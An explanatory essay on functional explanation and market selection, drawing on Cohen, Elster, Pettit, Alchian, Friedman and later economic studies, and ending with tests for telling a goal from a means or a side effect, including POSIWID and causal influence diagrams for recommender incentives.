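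Still, this doesn't refute Cohen's main point, which is about what people can know before they know the mechanism. Elster's objection to consequence laws goes further, because a third factor may produce both the practice and the conditions in which it would be useful. Suppose bakers' clubs exist in exactly those towns where a club would let bakers raise prices. These may all be small towns, with few enough bakers to agree on a price and to become friends. If the bakers formed the clubs for company, the law holds but the explanation is wrong. One could check by finding small towns where cheap bread from elsewhere makes price-fixing impossible. If the bakers there have clubs too, the power to raise prices probably isn't why clubs exist.

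Cohen is therefore right that good evidence for a functional explanation can come before the mechanism is known. But the evidence has to rule out third factors, which a correlation between a thing's usefulness and its presence can't do by itself. Finding the mechanism is often the most practical way to rule them out. Schwartz (2022), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, even argues that Elster's emphasis on mechanisms defends functional explanation better than Cohen's emphasis on laws.

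A consequence law alone also leaves out how quickly the practice will spread and what would stop it. Someone who believes in a designer and someone who believes in natural selection can agree that species have useful features because those features are useful. But they should expect different outcomes when a better design would require a harmful intermediate step.

### Selection that has not happened yet

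In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, Pettit (2000) concedes that there is no evidence of past selection for most social practices. He instead proposes *virtual selection*, a mechanism that is idle now but would start to operate if the practice came under threat. By analogy, a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts doesn't touch them unless something disturbs it. The posts explain why a gust of wind wouldn't send the ball far off course, but not why it started rolling or why it is still moving.

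Pettit's main social example is golf clubs. Suppose they exist only because people enjoy playing golf, but they also happen to give well-off members a relaxed way to make business contacts. If the fees rose sharply, members would think about leaving, realise they would lose those contacts, and in many cases stay. The contacts therefore make the clubs hard to get rid of, even though they didn't create them.

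In an example about criminal sentencing, Pettit imagines a society where the media publicise every outrageous crime, the public responds with outrage, and politicians must echo the outrage or risk losing their seats. In a short television clip, they can do this effectively only by calling for harsher penalties. A new government reduces sentences because it believes, on good evidence, that harsh ones are counterproductive. Sooner or later someone commits a terrible crime of the relevant kind, and the penalties go back up. Replacing the politicians would make no difference, since their successors would face the same pressure. A reform that changed only the penalties would probably not last, but one that gave politicians another convincing way to respond to the outrage might last.

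Pettit's reply works for claims about what would happen after a disturbance, which are the claims that matter for many practical purposes. It doesn't explain why a practice arose, or why people have it instead of another that would serve equally well. Pettit suggests that resilience is also evidence of a practice's history, because a practice that can survive a threat may already have survived one. That is a reasonable first guess, but golf clubs might never have faced a serious threat.

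Pettit also proposes that one of Cohen's consequence laws holds whenever an effect makes the practice that produces it resilient. This gives the law a mechanism but weakens it, because the law no longer implies that a useful practice will arise, only that it will tend to last once it exists.

A larger worry is that a standby mechanism is as easy to assume as a feedback loop. Unlike the posts beside the ball, people's reactions to a crisis that hasn't happened can't be seen. Pettit offers a useful check when he discusses the theory that unequal rewards persist because they attract people to essential but unpleasant jobs. If the inequality disappeared, everyone might notice these jobs going unfilled, but no individual could restore the old rewards alone. The explanation therefore fails unless a central body, such as a government, would step in.

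Anyone who claims virtual selection should state who would react, what they would do and why that would be enough to keep the outcome in place. The best evidence is what happened when the outcome was threatened in the past. For sentencing, a researcher could look for places that reduced their penalties and then had a notorious crime. If several kept the lower penalties, Pettit's suppositions do not hold there.

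### Four arguments under one name

Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa think much of the trouble comes from treating functional explanation as a single kind of argument, and they distinguish four kinds. A *history of selection* explains how a particular practice spread or lasted. An *isolated causal mechanism* models how practices of some general type could spread or last. *Functional analysis*, as Cummins proposed, breaks a system into components to show what each contributes. The fourth kind explains the behaviour of *goal-directed processes*, which they recognise by persistence and plasticity. The refusal to borrow could appear in all four kinds of explanation.

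| Form of argument | What it might show about the bakeries | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| History of selection | Bakeries with the rule outlasted others and trained the next owners | Why the first owners adopted the rule |
| Isolated causal mechanism | In a model with slumps and loans, such a rule spreads | Whether any real region worked like this |
| Functional analysis | Having no repayments helps a bakery to stay solvent | Why the bakery has the rule |
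| Goal-directed process | An owner watches the bakery's cash and cuts spending when it falls below a target | Why the owner chose that target |

They also hold that a goal-directed process like a thermostat's needs a built-in goal, a monitor, and something that acts on the difference between the goal and the monitored state. An owner who watches the cash balance has all three. The region, like the moth population, has none of them for the rule itself. By this standard, even a complete history of selection would give the rule a function without giving the region a goal.

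Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025) accept Elster's complaint about missing mechanisms but reject the requirement that nobody in the group recognise the effect, which they call an enormous mistake. The requirement comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who defined *latent* functions as consequences that participants neither intend nor recognise. Hardly any recurring practice has consequences that everyone involved has failed to notice, and benefits that nobody can see are hard to disprove. Merton's own example was the political machine, an illegal organisation that provided real services, and the people involved knew quite well what they were doing.

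They are right about this. Suppose one baker notices that rivals with loans keep closing and tells the others, and they all now keep the rule against borrowing for that reason. The feedback loop is stronger, but the functional explanation now fails Elster's fourth condition. Elster even excluded learning from rewards, on the grounds that the learner has to recognise what produces the reward.

It is harder to say whether the effect can be intended. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa treat deliberate design as a source of new variants, which selection then preserves or eliminates. This makes sense where many firms try different plans and most fail. But if a single firm adopts a routine and keeps it because it works as planned, the manager's intention seems enough to explain it.

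Intentions can also exist at one level and not at another. Every owner may intend to keep their bakery open, although nobody intends for 80 percent of the region's bakeries to refuse loans. The regional result is then optimization without intent.

Jackson describes an intermediate case in which people do not intend an effect at first but later recognise it and keep the practice on purpose. Many harmful practices could develop like this. A phone company might make its prices confusing through years of piecemeal changes, discover that confused customers pay more, and decide not to simplify the prices. The company could truthfully say that nobody planned the confusion, but that would be a poor excuse for keeping it.

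Separating the four forms prevents a good argument of one kind from being mistaken for evidence for another, but it can't show that any particular argument is true. For example, a model in which the rule spreads still has to be checked against what happened to actual bakeries.

### The evidence to ask for

To show that selection keeps a practice in place, an observer first needs evidence of variation. Some bakeries must have refused loans while others in similar conditions took them at the same time. If every bakery in the region has always refused loans, selection had no differences to act on, and a shared religion or a banking law would be a more likely explanation.

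There must also be *differential survival or copying*. To check for differential survival, the observer has to include the bakeries that closed and compare the survival rates of those that refused loans and those that took them. If 80 percent of the remaining bakeries refuse loans, 80 percent may always have done so. Records of where new owners trained would show whether the rule spreads by copying. In this example, copying determines whether the rule levels off at 43 percent or takes over nearly the whole region.

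The last requirement is *a link from the effect to survival*. Bakeries that refuse loans might survive twice as often only because most of them are in a district where sales hardly fell. Comparing bakeries within the same district would help to rule this out. Even then, refusing loans might help bakeries survive through some other effect, such as millers trusting owners who have no debts and letting them pay late when sales are low.

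A natural experiment could separate these possibilities. Suppose the banks suspend all loan repayments during one slump. If repayments caused the other bakeries to close, those bakeries should now survive about as often as the ones that refuse loans. If the millers' trust made the difference, the gap should remain. The answer would also help a government that wanted more ovens and cheaper bread, because suspending repayments in every slump would stop the rule from spreading if repayments were the cause, but would do little if trust was.

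## How strongly markets select among firms

Bakeries that refused loans took over most of their region in four slumps, because each slump closed 20 percent of them and 60 percent of their rivals. If each slump had closed 21 percent of their rivals instead of 60 percent, the same change would have taken about 220 slumps, or 1,100 years at one slump every five years. An explanation by selection therefore requires an estimate of how strong the selection is, as well as evidence that it occurs.

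Economists have mostly debated market selection in terms of profit. According to the *market selection hypothesis*, competition drives out firms that don't maximize profit, so economists can treat the remaining firms as if they all maximize it. If this is right, markets push firms toward maximum profit whatever their owners want, which would be a clear case of optimization without intent.

### Profit without foresight

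Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms survive by making a profit, whether through skill or luck. He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who pick roads out of Chicago at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving. If the stations move to another road, the remaining traffic will be there instead, even though no driver has changed course.

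The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise, and every owner truthfully tells an interviewer that they won't change their staff size. Firms that already use few workers per machine now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up using less labour, even though no firm changed its staffing.

Alchian acknowledged that this proves little. A firm has to do better than its actual competitors, not better than some ideal firm, so it can succeed even if every firm in the market performs badly. Long survival may also be due to luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if their heirs took over, about a dozen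 would be playing after a thousand years. A bakery's survival for a hundred years is therefore poor evidence that its policies are good, unless we know how many bakeries opened when it did.

Milton Friedman went further in a 1953 essay, which *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) quotes and tests. Friedman argued that a business that acts as a well-informed profit-maximizer would, whether from habit or even by chance, will prosper and gain the resources to expand. Other businesses will lose resources and need outside money to keep going. He concluded that profit maximization "summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival", and that economists may assume it without asking what managers think.

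A firm can make some profit while falling far short of the most it could make. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes Stephen Enke's 1951 argument that when firms compete actively, only those close to the optimum will earn enough to survive in the long run. This requires that some firm has already found the optimum, since selection can't favour a policy that nobody has tried. It also requires that conditions stay the same long enough for the less profitable firms to fail.

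### The time selection needs

Suppose a market has two types of firm, and the sales of one type grow faster by a constant rate *s*. If *x* is that type's share of the market, *x*₀ its share at the start and *t* the number of years, then

x/(1 − x) = x₀/(1 − x₀) × e^(st)

The left side is the ratio of one type's sales to the other's. A type that starts with 1 percent of the market has a ratio of 1/99, and it reaches half the market when the ratio is 1, so e^(st) must grow to 99. This happens when *st* is about 4.6, which takes about 230 years if the growth advantage is 2 percent a year and about 23 years if it is 20 percent.

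| Yearly growth advantage | Years from 1% to 10% of the market | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 120 | 230 | 340 |
| 5% | 48 | 92 | 136 |
| 20% | 12 | 23 | 34 |

These figures assume that the advantage stays the same throughout. If a new tax or a new kind of oven removed it after 20 years, a type with a 20 percent advantage would by then have 36 percent of the market. A type with a 2 percent advantage would have about 1.5 percent, a change that an observer would probably not notice.

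The advantage may also depend on how common the type is. A rye-bread bakery might do well when it is the only one in town but badly once there are ten. Such bakeries would then stop spreading long before they took over the market.

### When maximizers lose

Blume and Easley (2002) examined Friedman's claim in a mathematical model of a whole economy. In the main version there are no capital markets, so each owner can invest only in their own firm and must pay for this year's inputs out of last year's revenue. Production has constant returns to scale, so doubling the inputs doubles the output, and everyone foresees future prices correctly. Under these conditions, selection favours profit-maximizers. If two owners are equally patient and the one who maximizes profit consistently earns a higher return, the other's share of the capital shrinks toward zero.

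The condition about patience matters because survival in the model depends on the return on investment multiplied by the owner's *discount factor*, the value the owner puts on a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. Suppose one bakery turns each euro invested into 1.10 euros, and its owner's discount factor is 0.90. The product is 0.99. A second bakery turns each euro into only 1.05 euros, but its owner's discount factor is 0.95, so the product is about 0.998. If these figures persist, the less profitable bakery wins because its owner reinvests more.

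Even when only profit-maximizers survive, the economy may not behave as textbooks predict. As some firms grow, their output changes prices, which changes which firms are most profitable. Blume and Easley give examples in which these changes continue forever, either in cycles or in patterns that never repeat, and capital is repeatedly in the wrong firms.

Capital markets don't necessarily strengthen selection, even though investors can move money to the best firms. If all investors forecast correctly, they never fund the bad firms, so there are none for the market to eliminate. If investors disagree, those who are wrong may keep funding firms that don't maximize profit. Friedman's claim then holds only if these investors run out of money, and Blume and Easley found examples in which they grow richer instead. As their 2007 survey explains, optimists can bid up the price of an asset, and investors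 with correct beliefs sensibly respond by spending more now and saving less, so their share of the wealth shrinks.

In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) modeled firms with uncertain earnings and found that a firm that maximizes profit is practically certain to fail eventually. In their model, a firm's owner decides how much of its earnings to pay out and how much to keep as a reserve. The firm closes for good if the reserve runs out, and extra capital becomes less useful as the firm grows. Maximizing profit means maximizing the expected value of all future payouts, with later payouts counting for less. The best policy is to build the reserve up to a certain ceiling and pay out everything above it. Because the reserve never exceeds the ceiling, a long enough run of losses will exhaust it, and such a run is practically certain to occur sooner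 or later.

For example, suppose a bakery makes 10,000 euros in seven years out of ten and loses 10,000 in the other three, at random. Its owner keeps at most 50,000 euros in reserve. Five bad years in a row will close it, and the chance of that in any given five years is about 1 in 400, so the bakery will eventually close. A second owner starts with the same reserve but takes out only 2,000 euros every year, half the average profit, and leaves the rest in the bakery. The reserve tends to grow, so the bakery gets safer the longer it survives. It has at least an 88 percent chance of never closing.

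Dutta and Radner also show that almost all the firms still open after a long time will not have been maximizing profit, if new firms behave in sufficiently varied ways and investors will accept less than the highest possible return. This holds even if new firms keep arriving. It refutes the general claim that profit maximizers are the most likely to survive, but the effect can take a very long time to appear. The first bakery in the example lasts about 286 years on average, so over any period that a regulator or an owner cares about, the two policies' survival rates might be hard to tell apart.

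Both models leave out attacks on competitors. Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power, meaning it can affect its rivals' profits, may gain from "spiteful" behaviour. Suppose two bakeries each earn 100,000 euros a year, and one cuts its price so far that its own profit falls to 80,000 while the other's falls to 60,000. If the next slump closes the less profitable bakery, the price-cutter survives although it gave up profit. This would fail in a city with a thousand bakeries, because one bakery's price hardly affects any particular rival. Friedman's argument therefore holds only where firms are too small to hurt one another, which isn't the case in many markets.

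### Concrete plants and young firms

The models show what can happen, but not how fast selection works in practice. One way to find out is to ask why firms with more competitors tend to be more productive. Competition may close unproductive firms or lead firms to improve, and average productivity would rise either way.

Backus (2019), in *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, separated these explanations using data on American ready-mix concrete plants. Concrete starts to harden in the truck, so plants compete only with others nearby, and the country contains hundreds of separate markets. Concrete is also much the same everywhere, so Backus could measure output in cubic yards instead of dollars and avoid mistaking high prices for high productivity. The data cover about 7,400 plant observations in some 300 markets, from the 1982, 1987 and 1992 censuses.

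A very productive plant may deter competitors, which would make competition look less useful than it is. To avoid this bias, Backus used only the differences in competition that went with local demand, as measured by building permits and spending on roads. Where plants were one standard deviation more densely packed (a typical difference between markets), they produced 3.98 percent more from the same inputs. Improvement within plants accounted for 3.39 percentage points of this, a shift of sales toward productive plants for 0.25, and the closure of unproductive plants for 0.34, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

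Selection could have had a large effect here, since about a third of the plants disappeared between one census and the next. The split depends on assumptions about when owners decide to close and how productivity changes over time, but a second test that needed fewer assumptions supported the same conclusion. It found that even the most productive plants were more productive where competition was greater. If closures explained the whole pattern, competition should have made little difference among these plants, because they are the least likely to close.

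Earlier studies had found that unproductive concrete plants were more likely to close, and Backus does not rule out such selection. But Backus finds that it was not sufficiently stronger in competitive markets to explain why plants there were more productive. Those plants specialised more in concrete and used more hours of management relative to production work, so the explanation may lie in how people ran them.

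Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, looked for selection more directly by following 863 American firms from their founding in 2004 until 2011 and testing whether the better ones grew faster than others in the same sector. Profitability accounted for about 1.4 percent of the variation in sales growth, which gives little support to the idea that profitable firms reinvest their profits and take over the market.

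Labour productivity, which they measured as value added per employee, accounted for much more, 19 to 21 percent. But nearly all of this came from changes in productivity. A firm's average level of productivity over two years accounted for only about 0.1 percent, although in the growth equation one type's advantage comes from a lasting difference in level. Even the link with changes may be weak evidence of selection, because growth may cause the measured improvement. If a bakery's sales jump while its staff stays the same, its value added per employee rises automatically. Dosi and colleagues say they report associations, not causes.

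Closures fit the hypothesis somewhat better. Of the firms that closed, 36 percent were in the least productive fifth and 13 percent in the most productive. In a given year, about 9 percent of the least productive fifth closed, compared with about 4 percent of the most productive. If firms never moved between these groups, the more productive type would grow about 5 percent a year faster than the other, going from 1 percent of the market to half in roughly 90 years. Real selection through closure is probably slower, because firms do move between the groups and most are closer in productivity than the top and bottom fifths. Profitability had no significant effect on survival after controlling for other factors.

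Earlier research that Dosi and colleagues review suggests that owners differ in how much poor performance they will tolerate, which may help explain why some unprofitable firms last. A baker who loves the work may accept a low income for years, while one with a good job offer may close a bakery that is doing reasonably well. Alchian's claim that motives don't matter for survival is therefore too strong. Motives may not help a firm that has run out of money, but many owners decide to close before that happens.

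Other countries show much the same pattern. In the studies that Dosi and colleagues list, profitability accounted for 3 to 5 percent of the variation in growth among French and Italian manufacturers and about 5 percent in China. Several other studies found no clear link. Productivity accounted for 14 to 20 percent in China and four Western countries. In *Theories of market selection*, a survey of the field, Fontanelli (2023) adds that large productivity gaps between firms persist for a long time, and that growth in overall productivity comes mostly from learning within firms. There are exceptions, such as American retailing, where researchers have found that the opening and closing of shops contributes a lot to productivity growth.

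Selection could still matter over a century despite this evidence. Firms' sales often swing by tens of percent from year to year, so a steady advantage of 2 percent would explain almost none of the variation in growth, yet a firm that had it would eventually outgrow its rivals. Surveys may also miss the worst business plans, because nobody funds them or they fail within months. But the evidence counts against the idea that selection quickly removes every firm that falls short of maximum profit.

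### Copying and selection

A profitable practice can spread without any firm closing, because managers copy it. Alchian thought that many business customs that seem unreasoned, such as a conventional markup or the "proper" advertising policy, come from copying what once worked for someone. Managers have reason to copy when nobody knows the best policy, and following custom also makes them harder to blame if things go wrong. Some copy badly and improve on the original by accident, and others then copy the improvement.

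Alchian compares imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection. The comparison fits the apprentices who carried the rule against borrowing into new bakeries, because slumps determined which bakeries had apprentices to send. It fits less well when a manager decides which firms are successful and copies only those, because the manager is then selecting on purpose.

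A practice can spread along the same curve whether existing firms copy it or new firms replace those without it. Suppose every baker looks at one randomly chosen competitor each year and, if the competitor uses a new method, adopts it with a probability of 20 percent. The method spreads from 1 percent of bakeries to half in about 25 years, almost exactly as if it had given them a growth advantage of 20 percent. Such a curve is therefore not evidence that firms without the practice went under. To tell the difference, one has to follow individual firms and see whether they changed their methods or were replaced.

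Selection favours practices that actually help the firm, even if nobody notices, whereas imitation can spread any practice that appears to help. If the busiest bakery in town has blue shutters, other bakeries may copy them even though customers come for the location. But imitators can act before any firm goes bankrupt, and they can copy a method that loses money at first if they have seen it pay off elsewhere.

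How a harmful practice spreads affects how it can be stopped. Suppose more and more bakeries are making staff work through the night. If the practice spreads because bakeries that close at night go bankrupt, loans that carry those bakeries through a slump would slow it down. If it spreads because owners have read that successful bakeries never close, such loans would do little, but good evidence that night work doesn't pay might do a lot. Copying for profit also fails Jon Elster's conditions for a functional explanation, because the owners intend the benefit.

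### Whether the market aims at profit

The claim that "the market" aims at profit could mean that profit-seeking returns after a disturbance. Suppose half the bakers in a region lost interest in profit overnight, and only selection could restore profit-seeking. If profit-seekers had a growth advantage of 2 percent a year, their share would take about 110 years to rise from half to 90 percent. With an advantage of 20 percent, it would take 11 years. In practice the recovery might well be quicker, because lenders would press for repayment and disappointed investors would replace managers. But these people are themselves seeking money, so a quick recovery would mainly be evidence of their goals.

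The concrete plants suggest something similar, because competition made a difference mostly inside plants that stayed open. Managers may work harder because they fear closure, or owners may supervise better because they can compare their plant with others nearby. In the first case, selection matters as a threat, much like the posts beside Philip Pettit's rolling ball, except that managers can anticipate closure and act to avoid it. The process then depends on people's foresight, so Alchian's random travellers are a poor model of it.

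Competition usually pushes profits down, which counts against the claim if it is read as saying that the market tends toward high profits. In Blume and Easley's model of full competitive equilibrium, every firm maximizes profit but earns zero profit, meaning that its revenue just covers its costs. Each firm's attempt to earn more helps hold down the prices others can charge. A market can therefore favour firms that seek profit while leaving them with hardly any.

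The evidence supports a weaker claim, that a firm that keeps losing money will probably close unless somebody keeps funding it. Firms that cover their costs can survive while behaving in many ways, including generously, lazily or harmfully. How much freedom they have varies between markets. Among the young American firms, growth followed productivity somewhat more closely in industries where the largest firms had a smaller share of sales, and much less closely in high-tech industries, perhaps because new products there take years to pay off.

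Managers often say that competition leaves them no choice. A bakery owner might say that buying a filter for the oven's smoke would put the bakery out of business. This is a checkable claim about the size of *s*. If the filter costs a tenth of the bakery's sales and customers will switch for a few cents, the owner may be right. If it costs a thousandth of sales, and bakeries in the same town already differ by far more than that in rent and flour costs, competition is probably not stopping the owner from buying it.

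## Telling a goal from a means and a side effect

A bakery owner who refuses to buy a smoke filter is trying to save money, not to make smoke. Even if competition forced that choice, it would favour low costs, and the smoke would be a by-product. A process can therefore be goal-directed and harmful without having the harm as its goal. The harm may be a *means*, which helps bring about the goal, as a high price helps bring about profit. Or it may be a *side effect*, which the process produces but which does not help it succeed.

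Whether a harm is a means or a side effect affects which remedies will work. If someone sold a smokeless oven that was just as cheap to buy and run, the smoke would probably disappear, and no baker would have a reason to bring it back. When a harm is a means, removing it makes the process less successful, so a substitute is likely to appear.

### Selection for and selection of

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober explained the distinction with his young son's toy, a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of plastic discs, with holes that get smaller from the top disc to the bottom one (passage reproduced on the blog Hodges' Model, 2017). Shaking the cylinder sorts the balls by size. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, adds that the smallest balls are also the green ones. Every ball that ends up at the bottom is therefore green, but it got there because of its size, not its colour.

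In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober 2008) defines both terms generally. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait if organisms that have it do better on average, for whatever reason. Only selection for a trait can give it a selected effect.

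The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that nature could support this distinction. He argued that if two traits always occur together, selection could be for one and not the other only if a mind did the selecting or there were laws about which traits are fitter, and that neither exists. Sober replied that "selection for" is a causal notion. Fodor conceded that the toy's mechanism determines which trait it selects for, even though the toy has no mind, and Sober saw no reason why mechanisms in nature couldn't do the same. Sober seems right, because a large green ball would get stuck near the top and a small red one would fall to the bottom, whether or not anyone ever puts such balls in the toy.

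An observer who has seen only small green balls can't tell by watching whether they were selected for size or color. They need to see a ball with only one of the two traits, or look at the holes. Similarly, suppose the cheapest bakery ovens burn coal and smoke heavily, and bakeries that use them survive slumps more often. To find out whether the smoke helps, we could look at bakeries with cheap clean ovens and bakeries with expensive smoky ones. If the cheap clean ovens do just as well in a slump and the expensive smoky ones do badly, there was selection for low cost and only selection of smoke.

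Luque objects that the toy makes selection look like a filter, when selection need not eliminate anything. If ten birds reach an island with plenty of food, and one pair digests its food twice as fast as the others, that pair has more time to breed. Every bird thrives and leaves offspring, but the fast digesters' descendants make up a larger share of each new generation. Luque built a computer game on the same principle, in which blue balls triple in number every round and red balls double. Five rounds starting from one ball of each colour produce 243 blue balls and 32 red ones, so blue's share rises from half to 88 percent even though no balls are removed.

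Luque rightly takes this as a limit of the toy, but Sober's causal definition still applies to the birds, since one can ask whether fast digestion causes the extra chicks. Similarly, in a growing industry, a harmful practice may spread because it helps firms expand, and someone who looked only at which firms closed would miss it.

### Whether the purpose of a system is what it does

The management consultant Stafford Beer's slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does", often shortened to POSIWID, seems to leave no room for side effects. Beer used it in the 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise* and in many later talks. One of the book's examples is a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that Beer's car developed new faults while it waited. The company may have been running a system to reduce the money tied up in stock, but to Beer as a customer it was a system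 for not supplying spare parts. Beer admitted that such examples could be absurd, and took them to show that an observer imputes a purpose to a system.

nelhage (2025) points out that people now use the slogan in two ways. Some mean that anyone who wants to understand a complicated system should study what its parts actually do. When a message enters a piece of software, for example, does the software log it, or is it only supposed to? Others mean that if a system keeps doing harm, its designers or operators probably intend the harm, whatever they claim. nelhage regards the advice about studying behaviour as close to a truism, and the inference to intent as a rule of thumb that needs support from other evidence. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, goes further than either, and recommends starting from the assumption that a system's results are precisely what it was designed to produce.

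Scott Alexander criticized the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" in a 2025 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. If it were true, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of the New York bus system would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital tries to cure everyone but often fails because cancer is hard to cure. The buses are there to move people, and their emissions are a side effect.

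Alexander's best argument, made later in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, concerns prediction. If someone shows the hospital a cheap and easy way to cure more patients, the hospital will probably adopt it eventually. But if the cure rate is about to rise to 70 percent and someone proposes a way to lower it to 66, the hospital will refuse. We would expect both responses if the hospital's goal is to cure as many patients as possible, but neither if its goal is to cure two-thirds of them. This is the same test as dropping a large green ball into the toy, because it separates two descriptions that fit everything the hospital has done so far.

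In one reply defending the slogan, *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes…*, Reddy argues that it works where an outcome results from incentives and not from the difficulty of the task. A civil service that penalises risk will be slow but could speed up by changing what it penalises, so Reddy thinks it reasonable to count caution among its purposes. Reddy also holds that only individuals have goals, whereas systems have purposes. Founders, leaders and staff often want different things, so there may be no single intention behind a system.

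Reddy is right that a system's tendencies need not match anyone's intention, but the proposed criterion doesn't exclude side effects. A city could cut its buses' emissions by spending more on electric ones, so the emissions depend partly on the city's incentives, even though they are a side effect of running the buses.

*the purpose of a system is what it rewards*, a July 2025 post by a former employee of Meta and Google, narrows the slogan instead. No bus company rewards its staff for emitting carbon dioxide, so the emissions no longer count as part of its purpose. A commenter pointed out that rewards can be misleading too. A political party may reward its fundraisers for donations because it needs money to win power and power to change the law. Someone who looked only at the fundraisers' bonuses would mistake a means for the goal.

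Another commenter proposed that a system's purpose is whatever it does that helps it continue. Carrying passengers brings in the money and support for next year's buses, while emitting carbon dioxide does not. This proposal is close to that of a selected effect. The post's author worried, as Elster did, that such feedback loops are easy to make up.

Leah Libresco Sargeant, one of Alexander's commenters, made the most practical suggestion, which was to ask whether the system would switch if it could do the good without the bad. A cancer hospital surely would. Alexander liked the test but wondered who "the system" is. If a charity could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive, the donors might be glad to switch, but the chief executive might not. Because the answer depends on the person, whoever applies the test needs to specify who decides.

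Alexander also conceded that it makes sense to talk about the purpose of an undesigned system with no humans in it. Markets are an awkward case because they contain humans, but no one designed the result.

The slogan is sound as advice to study behaviour before mission statements. It is also partly justified as a criticism of people who keep a system running after they learn of the harm it does, because they can no longer call the harm an accident. But knowingly accepting a harm is different from aiming at it. We can't use the slogan to tell a goal from a means or a side effect, because a system "does" all three. To separate them, we need a claim about what would happen if the harm stopped helping.

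### A path from the decision to the objective

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) make such a claim precise with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One point stands for the agent's decision, one or more stand for its *utility* (the score it is trying to maximise), and the rest stand for other features of the world. In their main example, the decision is which posts to show someone, and the score is how many posts that person clicks on. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. They may also affect the person's opinions, which then affect their clicks.

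Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on an outcome X if, for every policy π\* that earns the highest expected score,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the score when the agent follows π\*, and E is the expected value given what the agent knows. X_d is the value X would have if the agent made a different decision d. U(X_d) is the score when X takes that value but the agent's actual decision affects everything else as usual. The formula therefore tests whether the agent's influence on X, taken alone, affects the score.

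They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it has a path of arrows that runs from the decision through X to the score. The path is necessary because the agent can't change X unless arrows lead from the decision to X, and changing X can't affect the score unless arrows lead from X to the score. The absence of such a path therefore rules out a harm as a means, even if every optimal policy produces the harm, as when every affordable bus gives off exhaust.

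A path through the harm to the goal shows only that the harm *could* be a means. In practice, the harm might have no effect on the goal, or it might work against it. If customers avoid bakeries that smell of smoke, a path runs from the oven through the smoke to profit, but the smoke lowers profit, so the owner has a reason to make less of it.

Everitt and colleagues also show how to remove the path from their recommender. The designers could train a separate model to predict what the person would have clicked on with their original opinions, and reward the recommender for those predicted clicks. Changing the person's opinions would then not increase the reward, but showing posts that suit their interests still would. The prediction model must not pick up the effects of earlier posts, so the designers might train it on how people respond to each post shown on its own.

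Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. Someone has to know which arrows to draw, and a diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. The diagrams are also poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time, which are common in markets.

### Cutting the link

The redesigned recommender suggests a general procedure, which is to leave the process free to produce the harm, stop the harm from adding to its success, and see whether the harm stops. Three invented recommenders illustrate what can happen. Each can show angry posts, which make readers angry, or calm posts, which leave them calm. The numbers are clicks per 100 posts.

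| Recommender | Angry posts, readers now angry | Angry posts, if readers had stayed calm | Calm posts, readers calm | Posts shown once the link is cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 8 | 10 | Calm |
| B | 14 | 12 | 10 | Angry |
| C | 14 | 14 | 10 | Angry |

At first all three recommenders show angry posts, because 14 clicks are better than 10. The designers then cut the link between anger and the score by counting only the clicks that readers would have made if they had stayed calm. Recommender A switches to calm posts, so its readers' anger was a means of getting clicks. Recommender C keeps showing angry posts and scores just as well as before, because people would have clicked on them anyway, so its readers' anger was a side effect.

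Recommender B is easy to misclassify. Its readers' anger added two clicks per 100 posts, so it was a means by the formula above, but the recommender shows angry posts even without that bonus. An observer should therefore check whether the score fell as well as whether the harm stopped. (Everitt and colleagues mention a narrower concept from earlier work by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, which counts an outcome as intended only if it determines what the best policy does. By that standard, anger would count for A but not for B.)

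A fine can't replace cutting the link as a test, because fines can reduce both means and side effects. If a city fines bakeries for smoke and the smoke stops, this shows only that the fine made smoke expensive. A perfectly enforced ban is no better, since it stops the harm whatever its role was. An imperfectly enforced ban can be informative, because people who were profiting from the harm may look for another way to produce it.

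The process also needs time to adjust. A recommender may respond as soon as its owners retrain it. But if the only pressure is selection among firms with slightly different growth rates, a harm that was once a means might persist for decades after it stopped being profitable.

### Smoke and endless feeds

A bakery's cheap coal oven raises profit by lowering the fuel bill. Its smoke also makes the neighbours ill, but their illness doesn't affect profit. If the wind carried all the smoke harmlessly out to sea, the bakery would earn just as much and the owner would keep the oven, so the illness is a side effect. Saving the price of a filter is a means to profit, which is probably why people sometimes say that firms "profit from pollution", but the bakery would save that money whether or not anyone fell ill. If the smoke instead raised the bakery's profit by driving customers away from a rival's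 terrace, its effect on those customers would be a means.

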